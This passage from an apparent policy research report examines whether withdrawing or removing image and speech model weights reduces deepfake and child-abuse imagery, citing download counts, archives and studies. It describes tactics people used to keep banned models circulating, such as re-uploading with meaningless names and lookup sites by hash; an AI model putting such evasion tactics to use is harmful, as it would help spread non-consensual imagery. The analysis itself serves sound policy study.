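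A relatively small group made most of these models. Only 2,804 users had uploaded any. Half of them had uploaded just one, while one user had uploaded 975.

Not all of the models were for making NCII. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders hid sexual purposes because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. A model that can draw a person's face can also be used for images not mentioned in its description. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they measured the supply of models and not the amount of abuse.

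Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. To compare Flux with Stable Diffusion, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with either name in their titles. They left out rarely used ones and read the names and descriptions of the rest.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| First public release | August 2022 | August 2024 |
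| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models made to depict real people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those models on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux models had nearly as many downloads on Civitai after five months as Stable Diffusion models had after 26 months, averaging about 144,000 a month compared with about 29,000. In December 2024, 44 per cent of the new Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample depicted real people.

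The surge in deepfakes made with Flux seriously weakens the claim that the danger comes mainly from old versions. Flux was the newest major open image generator at the time, and people adapted it to make deepfakes within weeks. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the surge to Flux's better pictures and to how cheaply people could adapt it. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 had disappeared the day Flux came out, people who wanted deepfakes would have had a replacement that many of them evidently preferred.

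But the comparison probably exaggerates Flux's lead. The researchers could include a model only if its title named its model family, and many deepfake models are named only after the person they depict. The comparison covered 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai, about 5 per cent of the number tagged "Celebrity". If uploaders of Flux models were more likely to name the family, perhaps because it was new and its LoRAs didn't work with anything else, the search would have missed more of the Stable Diffusion models.

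The upload dates also suggest that most of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models were based on older models. If no month exceeded December's 2,400 uploads, people uploaded at most 12,000 from August to December 2024, so at least 22,000 would have been on the site before Flux existed.

We can't tell how many of those were for version 1.5, because Hawkins and colleagues count it together with other Stable Diffusion versions, including SDXL, which by then had been available for more than a year. Kamachee and colleagues, who separated the versions, found more sexual content associated with SDXL than with the whole 1.x family. Together with Thorn's finding, this suggests that different groups of abusers may prefer different models, and that we shouldn't apply evidence about one group to another.

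### How investigators attribute an image to a version

An AI-generated picture does not usually reveal which model made it. Some programs store the names of the model and any LoRAs in the image file's metadata, which investigators can read. In 2024 the IWF analysed such metadata with CameraForensics to see how much it could learn about how offenders had made their images. But anyone can remove the metadata, and if it is still there, it may name a derivative whose base model investigators then have to identify. Investigators can also read what offenders say they use and look at the models offenders exchange.

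Missing metadata can distort a ranking of model versions. Suppose that offenders make 600 pictures with an old model and 400 with a new one. The old model's users leave the metadata in half of their pictures, while the new model's users, who have different software or are more careful, leave it in a tenth of theirs. Investigators can identify 300 pictures from the old model and 40 from the new one, so the old model seems to account for 88 per cent of the material when its real share is 60 per cent. The bias could equally run the other way, and readers can't judge its size without knowing how many pictures had no metadata.

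The IWF cannot see models and images that people keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted networks, and it believes there is a substantial amount of this material. The forums it can see attract people who care a great deal about anonymity and therefore avoid hosted models, so open models will account for a larger share of the images sampled there than of all AI-generated CSAM.

Many teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates use "nudifying" apps that don't show which model is running. At the end of 2023, Thiel knew of at least five recent cases of sexual images of schoolchildren made with models that appeared to derive from Stable Diffusion, though that attribution was an informed guess.

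Investigators could reduce some of this uncertainty by sampling the same forum repeatedly. The IWF did this in 2024, when it returned to a dark-web forum it had studied the year before and found 3,512 criminal AI images. A published count of the models named in the metadata at each visit, and of the images without metadata, would show whether an old version was becoming less common on that forum.

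### What offenders would have used instead

Even a perfect ranking of models by use could not show how much abuse depends on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it would not show how many offenders could switch to another model. Suppose that 70 of 100 offenders use 1.5. Withdrawing it would prevent very little abuse if all 70 could switch to SDXL or Flux in an evening, but a lot if 40 of them lacked the hardware or skill to switch.

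Thorn thought that if the developers of 1.5 had cleaned their training data and taken other precautions from the start, the benefit would probably have been limited unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had done the same. This is consistent with the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, in which further training restored most of what their filter had removed.

Thorn nevertheless wanted hosting sites to remove 1.5 and its derivatives, and developers to clean their data. One of its reasons is that if a model learned from pictures of a child's abuse, that abuse has helped to shape everything the model produces, including its harmless pictures. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to stop distributing the model, even if every offender would switch to another one.

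## What happened when publishers withdrew their own weights

In December 2023 Thiel asked for the distribution of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to stop, and in August 2024 Runway deleted its official copy. Researchers can treat the deletion as a natural experiment and compare what people did before and after it, but the comparison is less useful because much else changed that month.

### Runway deletes Stable Diffusion 1.5

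The model disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News, Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained".

Runway was also under some pressure. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had written to ask the company why the model was still publicly available. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article by AI safety experts, describes similar questions to Hugging Face and Civitai. It counts the removal as a victory, but says only that it came "seemingly in response to our questions". In the same week, French authorities charged Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging app Telegram, partly over the alleged distribution of CSAM there. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself.

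Runway's explanation is believable, since the model was almost two years old and Stability AI had released all its successors. But a company that only wants to stop maintaining a model can leave the files up and link to a newer one. Deleting them suggests that Runway no longer wanted to distribute the model.

The deletion broke software that fetched the model from Runway's page. The user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned on Hugging Face that the page was gone and advised people to use another source. In 2025 the user aki0327 was still trying to open the deleted page, hoping to train a personal version of the model with DreamBooth. This user mistook the error for a problem with the licence agreement and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user replied that the page no longer existed and named a copy with the same content. Most people had to do little more than change the address from which their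 software loaded the model.

The copy that most people moved to was ready within nine days of the deletion. Hugging Face dates the latest change to the copy's files to 7 September 2024.

### From six million downloads a month to three

Shortly before the removal, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, found that people and programs had downloaded 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in a month. The model was the site's most downloaded image generator, according to IEEE Spectrum. Around January 2025, Hawkins and colleagues reported just over 3 million downloads a month. The difference between these figures is not enough to conclude that the removal halved the use of the model.

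But these figures come from two different pages. Runway's page no longer existed in January, and the main copy had 2.98 million downloads that month, so Hawkins and colleagues were almost certainly looking at the copy. The change of page would have lowered the count even if nobody had given up the model. Automated systems that still requested Runway's page got an error and were no longer counted. The January figure also leaves out people who chose a different copy. In the ranking by Longpre and colleagues, a second copy of 1.5 had almost half as many downloads as the main one.

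Flux came out in August 2024, the same month Runway took down its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page. By January, the most popular version of Flux had about 1.1 million downloads a month, and some of those users would have left 1.5 even if Runway had kept the page up. To measure the effect of the removal, we would need to know how many downloads the page would have had in January if it had stayed up.

Later counts show a less clear pattern. The table also gives figures for the same account's companion inpainting model, which fills in selected parts of an existing image.

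| Month | Page | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Inpainting model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's | Over 6 million | Not reported | IEEE Spectrum |
| January 2025 | Main copy | 2.98 million | 0.56 million | Hugging Face |
| April 2025 | Main copy | 3.77 million | 3.31 million | Hugging Face |
| November 2025 | Main copy | 2.36 million | 0.48 million | Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | Main copy | 1.51 million | Not reported | Hugging Face |

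Downloads of 1.5 rose by about a quarter between January and April 2025, as we would expect if the removal had made the model hard to find at first and people then gradually found the copy. But downloads of the inpainting model rose almost sixfold over the same months and lost all of that gain by November. A popular program or a few large automated systems are a more likely cause of that jump than millions of hobbyists taking up inpainting in the spring and abandoning it by the autumn, and they could also have raised the count for 1.5.

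Downloads of 1.5 fell by 60 per cent in the eleven months after April. SDXL gives a rough comparison, because Stability AI left it on its official page throughout. Hawkins and colleagues give a combined figure of 5 million downloads a month for the two models, so SDXL had around 2 million in January 2025. It had 1.78 million in March 2026. Between those dates, downloads of 1.5 halved, while those of SDXL fell by only about a tenth.

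The gradual fall looks more like users leaving an old model for newer ones, or developers slowly retiring old automated systems. A delayed effect of the removal seems unlikely, because anyone who could find the copy in April 2025 could also find it a year later.

Even after that fall, the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 17 times as many downloads as the 86,500 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer model that Stability AI still offered officially. Automated systems account for an unknown part of the gap, but 1.5 was still widely downloaded after losing its official page.

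The removal therefore ended one official source and caused some inconvenience. New downloads fell by half between August and January, but the removal probably caused only part of that fall, and a good deal less than all of it. We know even less about its effect on harmful use. A few months after Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, Thorn still ranked it first among the models used by dedicated offenders, though some of Thorn's observations may have predated the deletion. The model also remained on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives.

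### Stability AI removes the filtered versions

Stability AI later withdrew Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the versions it had trained on filtered images. The date is unclear, but the official page for the higher-resolution version of 2.1, *stable-diffusion-2-1*, was still online on 24 September 2025, and the page for the standard-resolution version, *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, was online on 26 September.

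The best clue to the end date comes from a student on an online course, who described a failed exercise in *Repository Not Found for url*. The exercise used Stable Diffusion 2.0. The course's software couldn't find the model on its own server, so it tried Hugging Face, which also failed. The request code in the error message begins with an encoded time, which corresponds to 15 December 2025. If Stability AI removed all the 2.x models together, it did so between late September and mid-December.

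No confirmed statement from the company explains the decision. *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, a web page written by an AI system, attributes the removal to a tidying of the company's range and preparation for the European Union's AI Act. It presents this as the official reason but does not quote the company. Both motives are plausible, but AI systems are good at producing plausible motives, so the explanation should count as a rumour until somebody finds the original statement.

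According to the same page, new installations of AUTOMATIC1111, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion, failed because Stability AI had also removed its code for these models from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program fetched that code during installation, and its developers fixed the problem by switching to a copy. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, had recorded about 5,000 forks of the code, which are copies under other people's accounts. The user who wanted to train 1.5 with DreamBooth was using the same program, so withdrawing the newer models could briefly hinder people who only wanted the old one.

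The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft's online catalogue of models for business customers still listed *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* in March 2026. A publisher that supplied its model to several distributors has to end each arrangement separately.

By the end of 2025, the filtered 2.x models were no longer available from their main official source, while people and programs were still downloading a copy of the unfiltered 1.5 more than 2 million times a month. The withdrawal probably did little to increase misuse directly, because people who wanted sexual images had mostly ignored 2.x. But it took an option away from lawful users. The image network in 2.1 is about the same size as the one in 1.5, so it suited people with modest hardware. Anyone who now wants a small, official Stable Diffusion model has fewer places to look, and the most visible alternative is a copy of the version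 with the weakest safeguards.

### Copies made before the withdrawal

Runway and Stability AI withdrew models that had been public for years. Three models from Microsoft and one commercial app help test whether publishers have more success when they act within hours or days.

| Release | When its makers withdrew it | Reason they gave | Known copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude | Late June 2019 | Too likely to be misused | Circulating by 2 July |
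| WizardLM-2 | April 2024, within hours | A missed safety test | Made before the withdrawal |
| VibeVoice text-to-speech | By 4 September 2025, within 10 days | Misuse after release | Online by 4 September |
| Mage-Flow | After 28 July 2026 | None known | Made before the withdrawal |

DeepNude was a $50 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes and ran on the buyer's own computer. Its makers took it offline after the news site Motherboard wrote about it. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

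When DeepNude's creators withdrew the app, they predicted that some copies would be shared online but did not want to be the ones selling it, Thalen reports in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*. By 2 July, hundreds of people were exchanging versions with the payment check removed, according to The Register (2019). GitHub banned copies of the app, but they continued to spread elsewhere.

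The makers also said they would release no further versions, but existing copies already worked well enough for people who wanted fake nudes. The price had probably been a bigger obstacle to them than the app's faults, and the withdrawal made the app cheaper for some of them.

WizardLM-2 is the clearest example of how quickly published weights spread. Microsoft researchers published this language model in April 2024 and took it down a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), a summary of press coverage, adds that company policy requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve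 every model before publication. The board tests, for example, whether a model will create violent or disturbing content. The rule was sensible, but enforcing it a few hours after the upload was too late to keep copies from spreading.

OctoAI, which ran open models on its servers for customers, added WizardLM-2 as soon as it came out and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, written within days, the company explained that it had kept the model available as an experiment and had run its own toxicity test. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model from which Microsoft's researchers had made it, so a count of uses of "WizardLM-2" would have missed all of OctoAI's customers.

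The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is better evidence about copying than about risk. Microsoft withdrew the model because nobody had done the test, not because the test had found a problem. The Mistral model it was built on also remained available, so even a perfect recall would have done little to hinder someone who wanted a powerful language model for harmful purposes.

VibeVoice is more worrying, because Microsoft had found actual misuse. The model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of realistic speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 and had taken the project down by 4 September, when somebody put a backup online. In a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft said it had removed the text-to-speech code because people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its purpose (*VibeVoice*, 2025). An earlier wording of the notice presented the closure as temporary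 (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft removed the code but not all of the weights. In 2026 its project page still linked to the text-to-speech model with 1.5 billion weights, although Microsoft had disabled the demonstration. The page did not list the larger model, which has about 7 billion weights, but by then people could get a version that, according to its Hugging Face page, a contributor had adapted for a widely used software library. The adaptation makes the model easier to use than the original release, since people can run it with software they already have.

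In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model. As a precaution against deepfakes, it comes with prepared voices, and anyone who wants a custom voice has to contact the company. This design is sensible for people who just need an article read aloud, but a fraudster who wants to imitate a particular person has no reason to switch to it while copies of the August release still work. The case resembles Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its filtered successors, except that only about three months separated the two VibeVoice releases.

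Microsoft released its image generator Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Four days later, another organisation was already offering files on Hugging Face converted for a popular image program. Microsoft removed Mage-Flow, its faster Turbo version and its image-editing version some time after 28 July, when one of the official pages, *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still online. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short news digest, gives no reason for the removal but reports that several converted versions remained available.

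People made those conversions so the model could run on ordinary graphics cards or Apple computers, not to get around a withdrawal. Other people keep copies on purpose. One person re-uploaded the original files to Hugging Face from a private archive, saying this kept them available to researchers. The model's licence allowed it.

"Time until the first copy" is therefore a less useful measure than it sounds. For WizardLM-2 and Mage-Flow it is negative, because people copied the weights before the publishers withdrew them. Publishers that withdraw a model quickly reduce the number of people who have it, but they can't do much about the handful who download everything interesting on the first day. Those people are also the most likely to convert a model or upload it again.

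### Retracted datasets

Researchers have been withdrawing datasets for longer than model weights, and the later use of a dataset is easier to trace because scientists usually name their data in their papers. Someone who makes fake nudes has no reason to name the model they used.

Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, from its website in June 2019. It told the Financial Times that the related research challenge was over. But a group at Imperial College London had prepared its own version, with the faces cropped and aligned, and offered it as training data for a competition that same year.

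*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) also used the Imperial version. Its researchers were studying how training face recognition on people's photographs affects their privacy, so they had good reason to take the withdrawal seriously. They still used the data, for a limited purpose, because a realistic experiment required a modern model trained on a large dataset.

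In 2021 Peng and colleagues examined three retracted image datasets: MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC (video of people on a university campus) and Tiny Images. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that they found DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M still widely available on file-sharing websites and in derived versions. Published papers had used the retracted datasets hundreds of times in the months after they were withdrawn.

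These users were scientists writing under their own names, many of them in peer-reviewed papers. The retraction did little to deter them, so withdrawing a model would probably not deter anonymous offenders any more. The comparison isn't exact, because scientists, unlike offenders, need the old dataset to compare their results with earlier ones.

Searches can also understate how much people still use withdrawn data. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) describes a search of GitHub by dataset name that found no machine-learning system built on the withdrawn datasets, but it also cites earlier work that found 21 projects still using MS-Celeb-1M.

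LAION-5B had a better replacement than most withdrawn datasets. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), LAION took it offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION, the Stanford group and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain together removed more than 2,000 links to suspected CSAM. These links were a tiny share of the dataset, so the difference is too small to notice for almost any lawful purpose.

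Researchers who moved to Re-LAION-5B lost almost nothing, whereas people who moved to Stable Diffusion 2.0 had to give up a good deal. A safer successor like Re-LAION-5B is therefore the kind most likely to displace its predecessor among lawful users. But nobody seems to have counted how many researchers switched, and anyone who saved the old list of links still has it.

Removing a link from the list did not remove the picture from the website hosting it. When someone found their medical records through the dataset and wanted them removed, a LAION author replied that the website was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images". Cleaning the list also did not change models already trained on the old data. Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had deleted 1.5 the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset.

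*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an earlier LAION collection, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is "often a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems. Companies hold similar collections privately, and outsiders can't inspect those. Withdrawing weights raises the same worry, because careful researchers may feel bound to stop using a model while everyone else keeps their copies. But the argument applies only if withdrawal ends all access, and a publisher could take a model down for the public and still let auditors examine it.

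### Withdrawals that may have worked

All these cases are known because people wrote about them, which may make withdrawal look less effective than it is. Journalists have a story when a deleted model turns up all over the internet, but if a university group deletes a model that forty people had downloaded and nobody uploads it again, the deletion goes unreported and usually leaves no trace.

The number of downloads before the withdrawal probably matters a great deal. Let n be the number of people who have downloaded a model and q the chance that any one of them uploads it again. If they act independently, the chance that it reappears is

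P(reappears) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that one downloader in a thousand would re-upload a withdrawn model. A model with 5,000 downloaders then has a 99.3 per cent chance of reappearing, but one with 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance. The actual proportion varies, because people are more likely to re-upload a model they think is valuable, and news of a withdrawal may encourage them. That would make famous models even harder to withdraw but make little difference to obscure ones.

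Press coverage then exaggerates the difference. If publishers withdrew 100 models and 50 never reappeared, half of the withdrawals would have succeeded. But if journalists wrote about 20 of the models that came back and one of those that didn't, 20 of the 21 known cases would be failures.

The creators of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after an audit found offensive labels, and this withdrawal may have worked. *Automating Ambiguity* names only DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M as still widely available, which might mean that Tiny Images had become harder to get. But *Multimodal datasets* summarises the same study by Peng and colleagues without making an exception for Tiny Images, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the withdrawal worked.

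A withdrawal can also partly succeed. When Microsoft disabled its VibeVoice demonstration, people who couldn't install a speech model lost an easy way to use it. Some of them may have wanted to fake a voice on impulse and then given up. Download figures and news reports wouldn't show this, so we don't know how many people gave up.

If Hugging Face keeps the hashes of deleted files, it could estimate how often withdrawals work. It could take every model that a publisher removed in a given year and check whether the same weights reappeared on another page. The check would miss quantized and further-trained versions, and copies on other sites. But it would include models that nobody wrote about, and Hugging Face could compare models that had 50 downloads with models that had 50,000.

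## Removals by hosting sites and copyright notices

Runway and Microsoft took down models they had published themselves. A hosting site can also disable a model against its uploader's wishes, and the uploader or the model's fans may then try to put it back.

### From a complaint to a disabled page

Removal often starts with a complaint. When a journalist asked Hugging Face in July 2025 about models for making sexual deepfakes, the company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules. It invited people to report such models on the site or by email, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

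Thorn reports finding what appeared to be a copy of LAION's image dataset on Hugging Face after LAION had taken the dataset offline. Thorn notified Hugging Face, which filed a report on the copy's page and told the uploader how to comply with its content policy. Hugging Face then disabled access to the copy, as it had done with GPT-4chan in 2022.

Hosting sites don't always remove models after complaints. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the deepfake models it had reviewed, and the company removed only some of them. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders, who still had many similar models on the site. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a similar outcome for language models. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but in July it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards, and many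 remained in November.

Sites could also use hashes to block exact re-uploads of banned files, and Civitai already identifies its models by hash. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models made for harmful purposes, recommends that hosting sites share the hashes of models that break their rules. Otherwise each site has to find the same file on its own.

### Promises about models that can make CSAM

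In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched Safety by Design, a set of voluntary principles for preventing the use of AI in child sexual abuse. Ten companies signed at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined later. Thorn does not list Hugging Face as a signatory, but both Hugging Face and Civitai helped write the accompanying paper.

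Thorn cites that paper as evidence of a consensus that companies should, at a minimum, suspend access to models that can produce CSAM until those models have safeguards. Thorn considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 a clear example of such a model.

That August, two AI safety experts asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted 1.5 and models derived from it, and IEEE Spectrum published the answers. Hugging Face's spokesperson did not address the question directly, but said the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. Civitai said it did not know what data 1.5 had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

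Civitai's answer is hard to defend. The Stanford Internet Observatory had reported CSAM in the training data eight months earlier, and six months before that, it and Thorn had described the misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Civitai also asked for evidence of misuse, but the test in the paper it had helped write was only whether a model could produce the material. Hugging Face never had to decide whether to remove the model, because Runway deleted the official page.

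Companies told Thorn that they did not know which models qualified and lacked the technology to detect CSAM on a large scale. Thorn adds that businesses built on offering models have a financial incentive not to remove them. Payment companies changed that incentive for Civitai the following year.

### Civitai bans models of real people

By November 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It sold a virtual currency called Buzz, which users could offer as a reward to anyone who made the model or picture they wanted. In August 2024 Civitai banned such requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues could still find them on the site when they wrote their paper.

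Payment companies forced much larger changes in 2025:

- On 23 April, Civitai tightened its content rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site also stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.
- These concessions weren't enough. Civitai lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on 23 May, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).
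- In Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, the company banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not. The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford.

Civitai said it imposed the ban because specialist payment companies required it before they would continue negotiations, and because governments were becoming stricter. It cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law, signed that week, against non-consensual intimate imagery. The payment companies probably determined the timing, since Civitai said it had to finish the removals within the week to prepare for their service. It also said it might allow such models again if it could verify that the people depicted had consented.

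Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, some sooner than users had expected. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, quotes a member of a group trying to save the models, who said that "many thousands" could not be backed up. In a Telegram channel for non-consensual AI pornography, a prolific creator complained that the removals had affected them badly.

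Enforcing the ban on new uploads is harder. Software may recognise a film star, but Maiberg points out that it can't detect whether a model depicts a private individual.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai users had begun organising an archive when the pressure from payment companies became public, before the ban. By July 2025 they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. The group's Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

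The uploaders gave the models names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People used a separate website, which could look up a deleted model by its name, old address or hash and link to the copies. 404 Media's reporter found the models the same way, using a list of hashes from the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had collected data from Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) before the ban. Hugging Face could have checked its files against the same list. It did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Its rules forbade sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

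Two studies from 2026 looked at what survived, and their figures appear to conflict with 404 Media's:

| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | About 10% | Models of real people that Civitai deleted; this share had turned up on Hugging Face |
| Wang and colleagues | 12% | Harmful models listed on an archive site; Civitai had already removed this share |
| Cui and colleagues | 63% | Sexual models shared on 4chan through one archive; the original site had deleted this share at least once |

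Only the first figure estimates how many deleted models came back, and it is rough. 404 Media counted only copies on Hugging Face that it could find through one website, and people were still uploading more. A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use, if the archivists saved the popular ones first.

Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that those sites restrict, mostly sexual content. They found 8,318 on an archive site that publishes no content rules, and 997 of these had disappeared from Civitai. The researchers could not calculate the share of banned models that survived, because they did not know how many the archive had missed.

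They describe a mass migration to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. "Copying" seems more accurate than "migration", because most of the archived models had not been banned from their original sites, and the number of new harmful models on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. So many additions on one day also look more like an automated backup than thousands of people deciding to move.

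The archive links to files hosted elsewhere, many of them on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face pages belonging to only 424 accounts. Four in five pages had no description, which makes it harder for users to notice and report what they contain. But a moderator who already had the list could review all 942 pages fairly quickly.

Deleting whole pages, though, would probably also remove many ordinary models. Two of the pages held the same 9,982 files, and the study had classified just 365 of those as harmful. The search may have missed some harmful models among the rest, but deleting only files with matching hashes would leave the ordinary ones in place.

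In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual fakes. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 4,216 working links to models, including links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all of the sexual models were available through a single archive, and the original sites had deleted about 900 of them at least once.

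Deleted models were still circulating among people who wanted to misuse them. But the study counted only working links, which excluded any model that had vanished completely, so its 63 per cent figure does not measure how often removal fails.

### Meta's copyright notices

A copyright owner can often get a page removed faster than someone complaining about abuse. Under American law, a hosting site can avoid liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice, so it has a strong reason to comply without first deciding who is right. The uploader can challenge the removal.

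In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan as a torrent. People who download a torrent get pieces of the files from one another's computers, so no single company hosts them. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. One notice concerned llama-dl, a GitHub project containing a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub disabled the project.

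The notices made the weights harder to find on those sites but could not stop the torrent. Software for running LLaMA also remained available, including llama.cpp, which worked on ordinary laptops and did not contain the weights. In July Meta published Llama 2, a better model that people could download legally, so most had little reason to look for the leaked one. This release probably did more to displace the original LLaMA than the notices did.

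Copyright notices would have done little to remove the models that Civitai banned. A woman whose face appears in a LoRA's output usually doesn't own the copyright in the LoRA, and the person who made it doesn't want it removed. Even a developer may not pursue its claim, as when Stability AI dropped its request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5. Civitai's ban didn't require a complaint from a copyright owner, so it could cover tens of thousands of models at once.

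### Whether removal reduces abuse

This evidence may mean that removal only moves files. The 4chan links support that reading, and so does a study of the period around Civitai's ban, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether activity on three other sites then fell.

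To predict what would have happened in each deepfake section without the events, they used a weighted average of other pornographic sections of the same site. This average had followed a similar path to the deepfake section before the events. 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than predicted, and the deepfake section of another site received 737 more. None of the sections they analysed showed a statistically significant fall.

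The study can't isolate the effect of removing models. It counted posts, and Civitai's rule changes came in the same few weeks as the other events. One site's activity had also begun to rise in March. The increase on 4chan is ambiguous because 86 per cent of a sample of opening posts on that board asked somebody else to make a fake. People who could no longer find a model might make such requests, so a rise in requests could mean that removal had made models harder to get.

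The other reading is that removal reduces discovery, payment and casual use, even if the files survive. The ban provides some evidence for this friction argument. Before the ban, Civitai's visitors could browse models of celebrities by name, with sample pictures. Afterwards, they had to know about a separate archive and look for files with meaningless names on another site. Tensor.Art, a competitor, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment companies, which left creators with fewer easy places to go (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

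But casual users don't necessarily need to find a model. On the 4chan board, people post a photograph and wait for someone more skilled to make the fake. The most prolific producer made 780 pictures and videos in the 41 days. One person with a private collection of models can make fakes for hundreds of others, who then don't have to search for a model. Wang and colleagues also found 3,930 listings for harmful models at two companies that run image models on their own servers, so customers don't have to download anything.

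Many abusers don't need a model of a particular person. Cui and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the sexual fakes depicted non-celebrities, and current tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph. Deleting celebrity LoRAs doesn't prevent this abuse. In July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on request, and that only 3 per cent of the image tools had any moderation (Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's children's commissioner referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Hugging Face could switch these tools off because they run on its site.

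Each reading is probably right for some models. Like a withdrawal by a publisher, a removal is more likely to last for a LoRA of a little-known influencer than for a famous base model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Researchers could test this with Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. They could divide the people depicted into those whose models survive in an archive and those whose models have vanished, then count new sexual fakes of each group before and after May 2025. They would have to compare people who were about equally popular targets before the ban, since the archivists probably saved models of the most popular ones first. They would also have to check for replacement models, because somebody can train one from about 20 photographs.

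If fakes of people whose models vanished fell more than fakes of people whose models survived, that would suggest that deleting the last public copy prevents some abuse. If the trend was the same for both groups, abusers had probably found other methods. A third group, of people who had never had a model on Civitai, would help to measure the effect of making files harder to find. If fakes of people with surviving models fell relative to this third group, the added difficulty had probably reduced abuse even though the files still existed.

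## Licence terms and their reach over earlier versions

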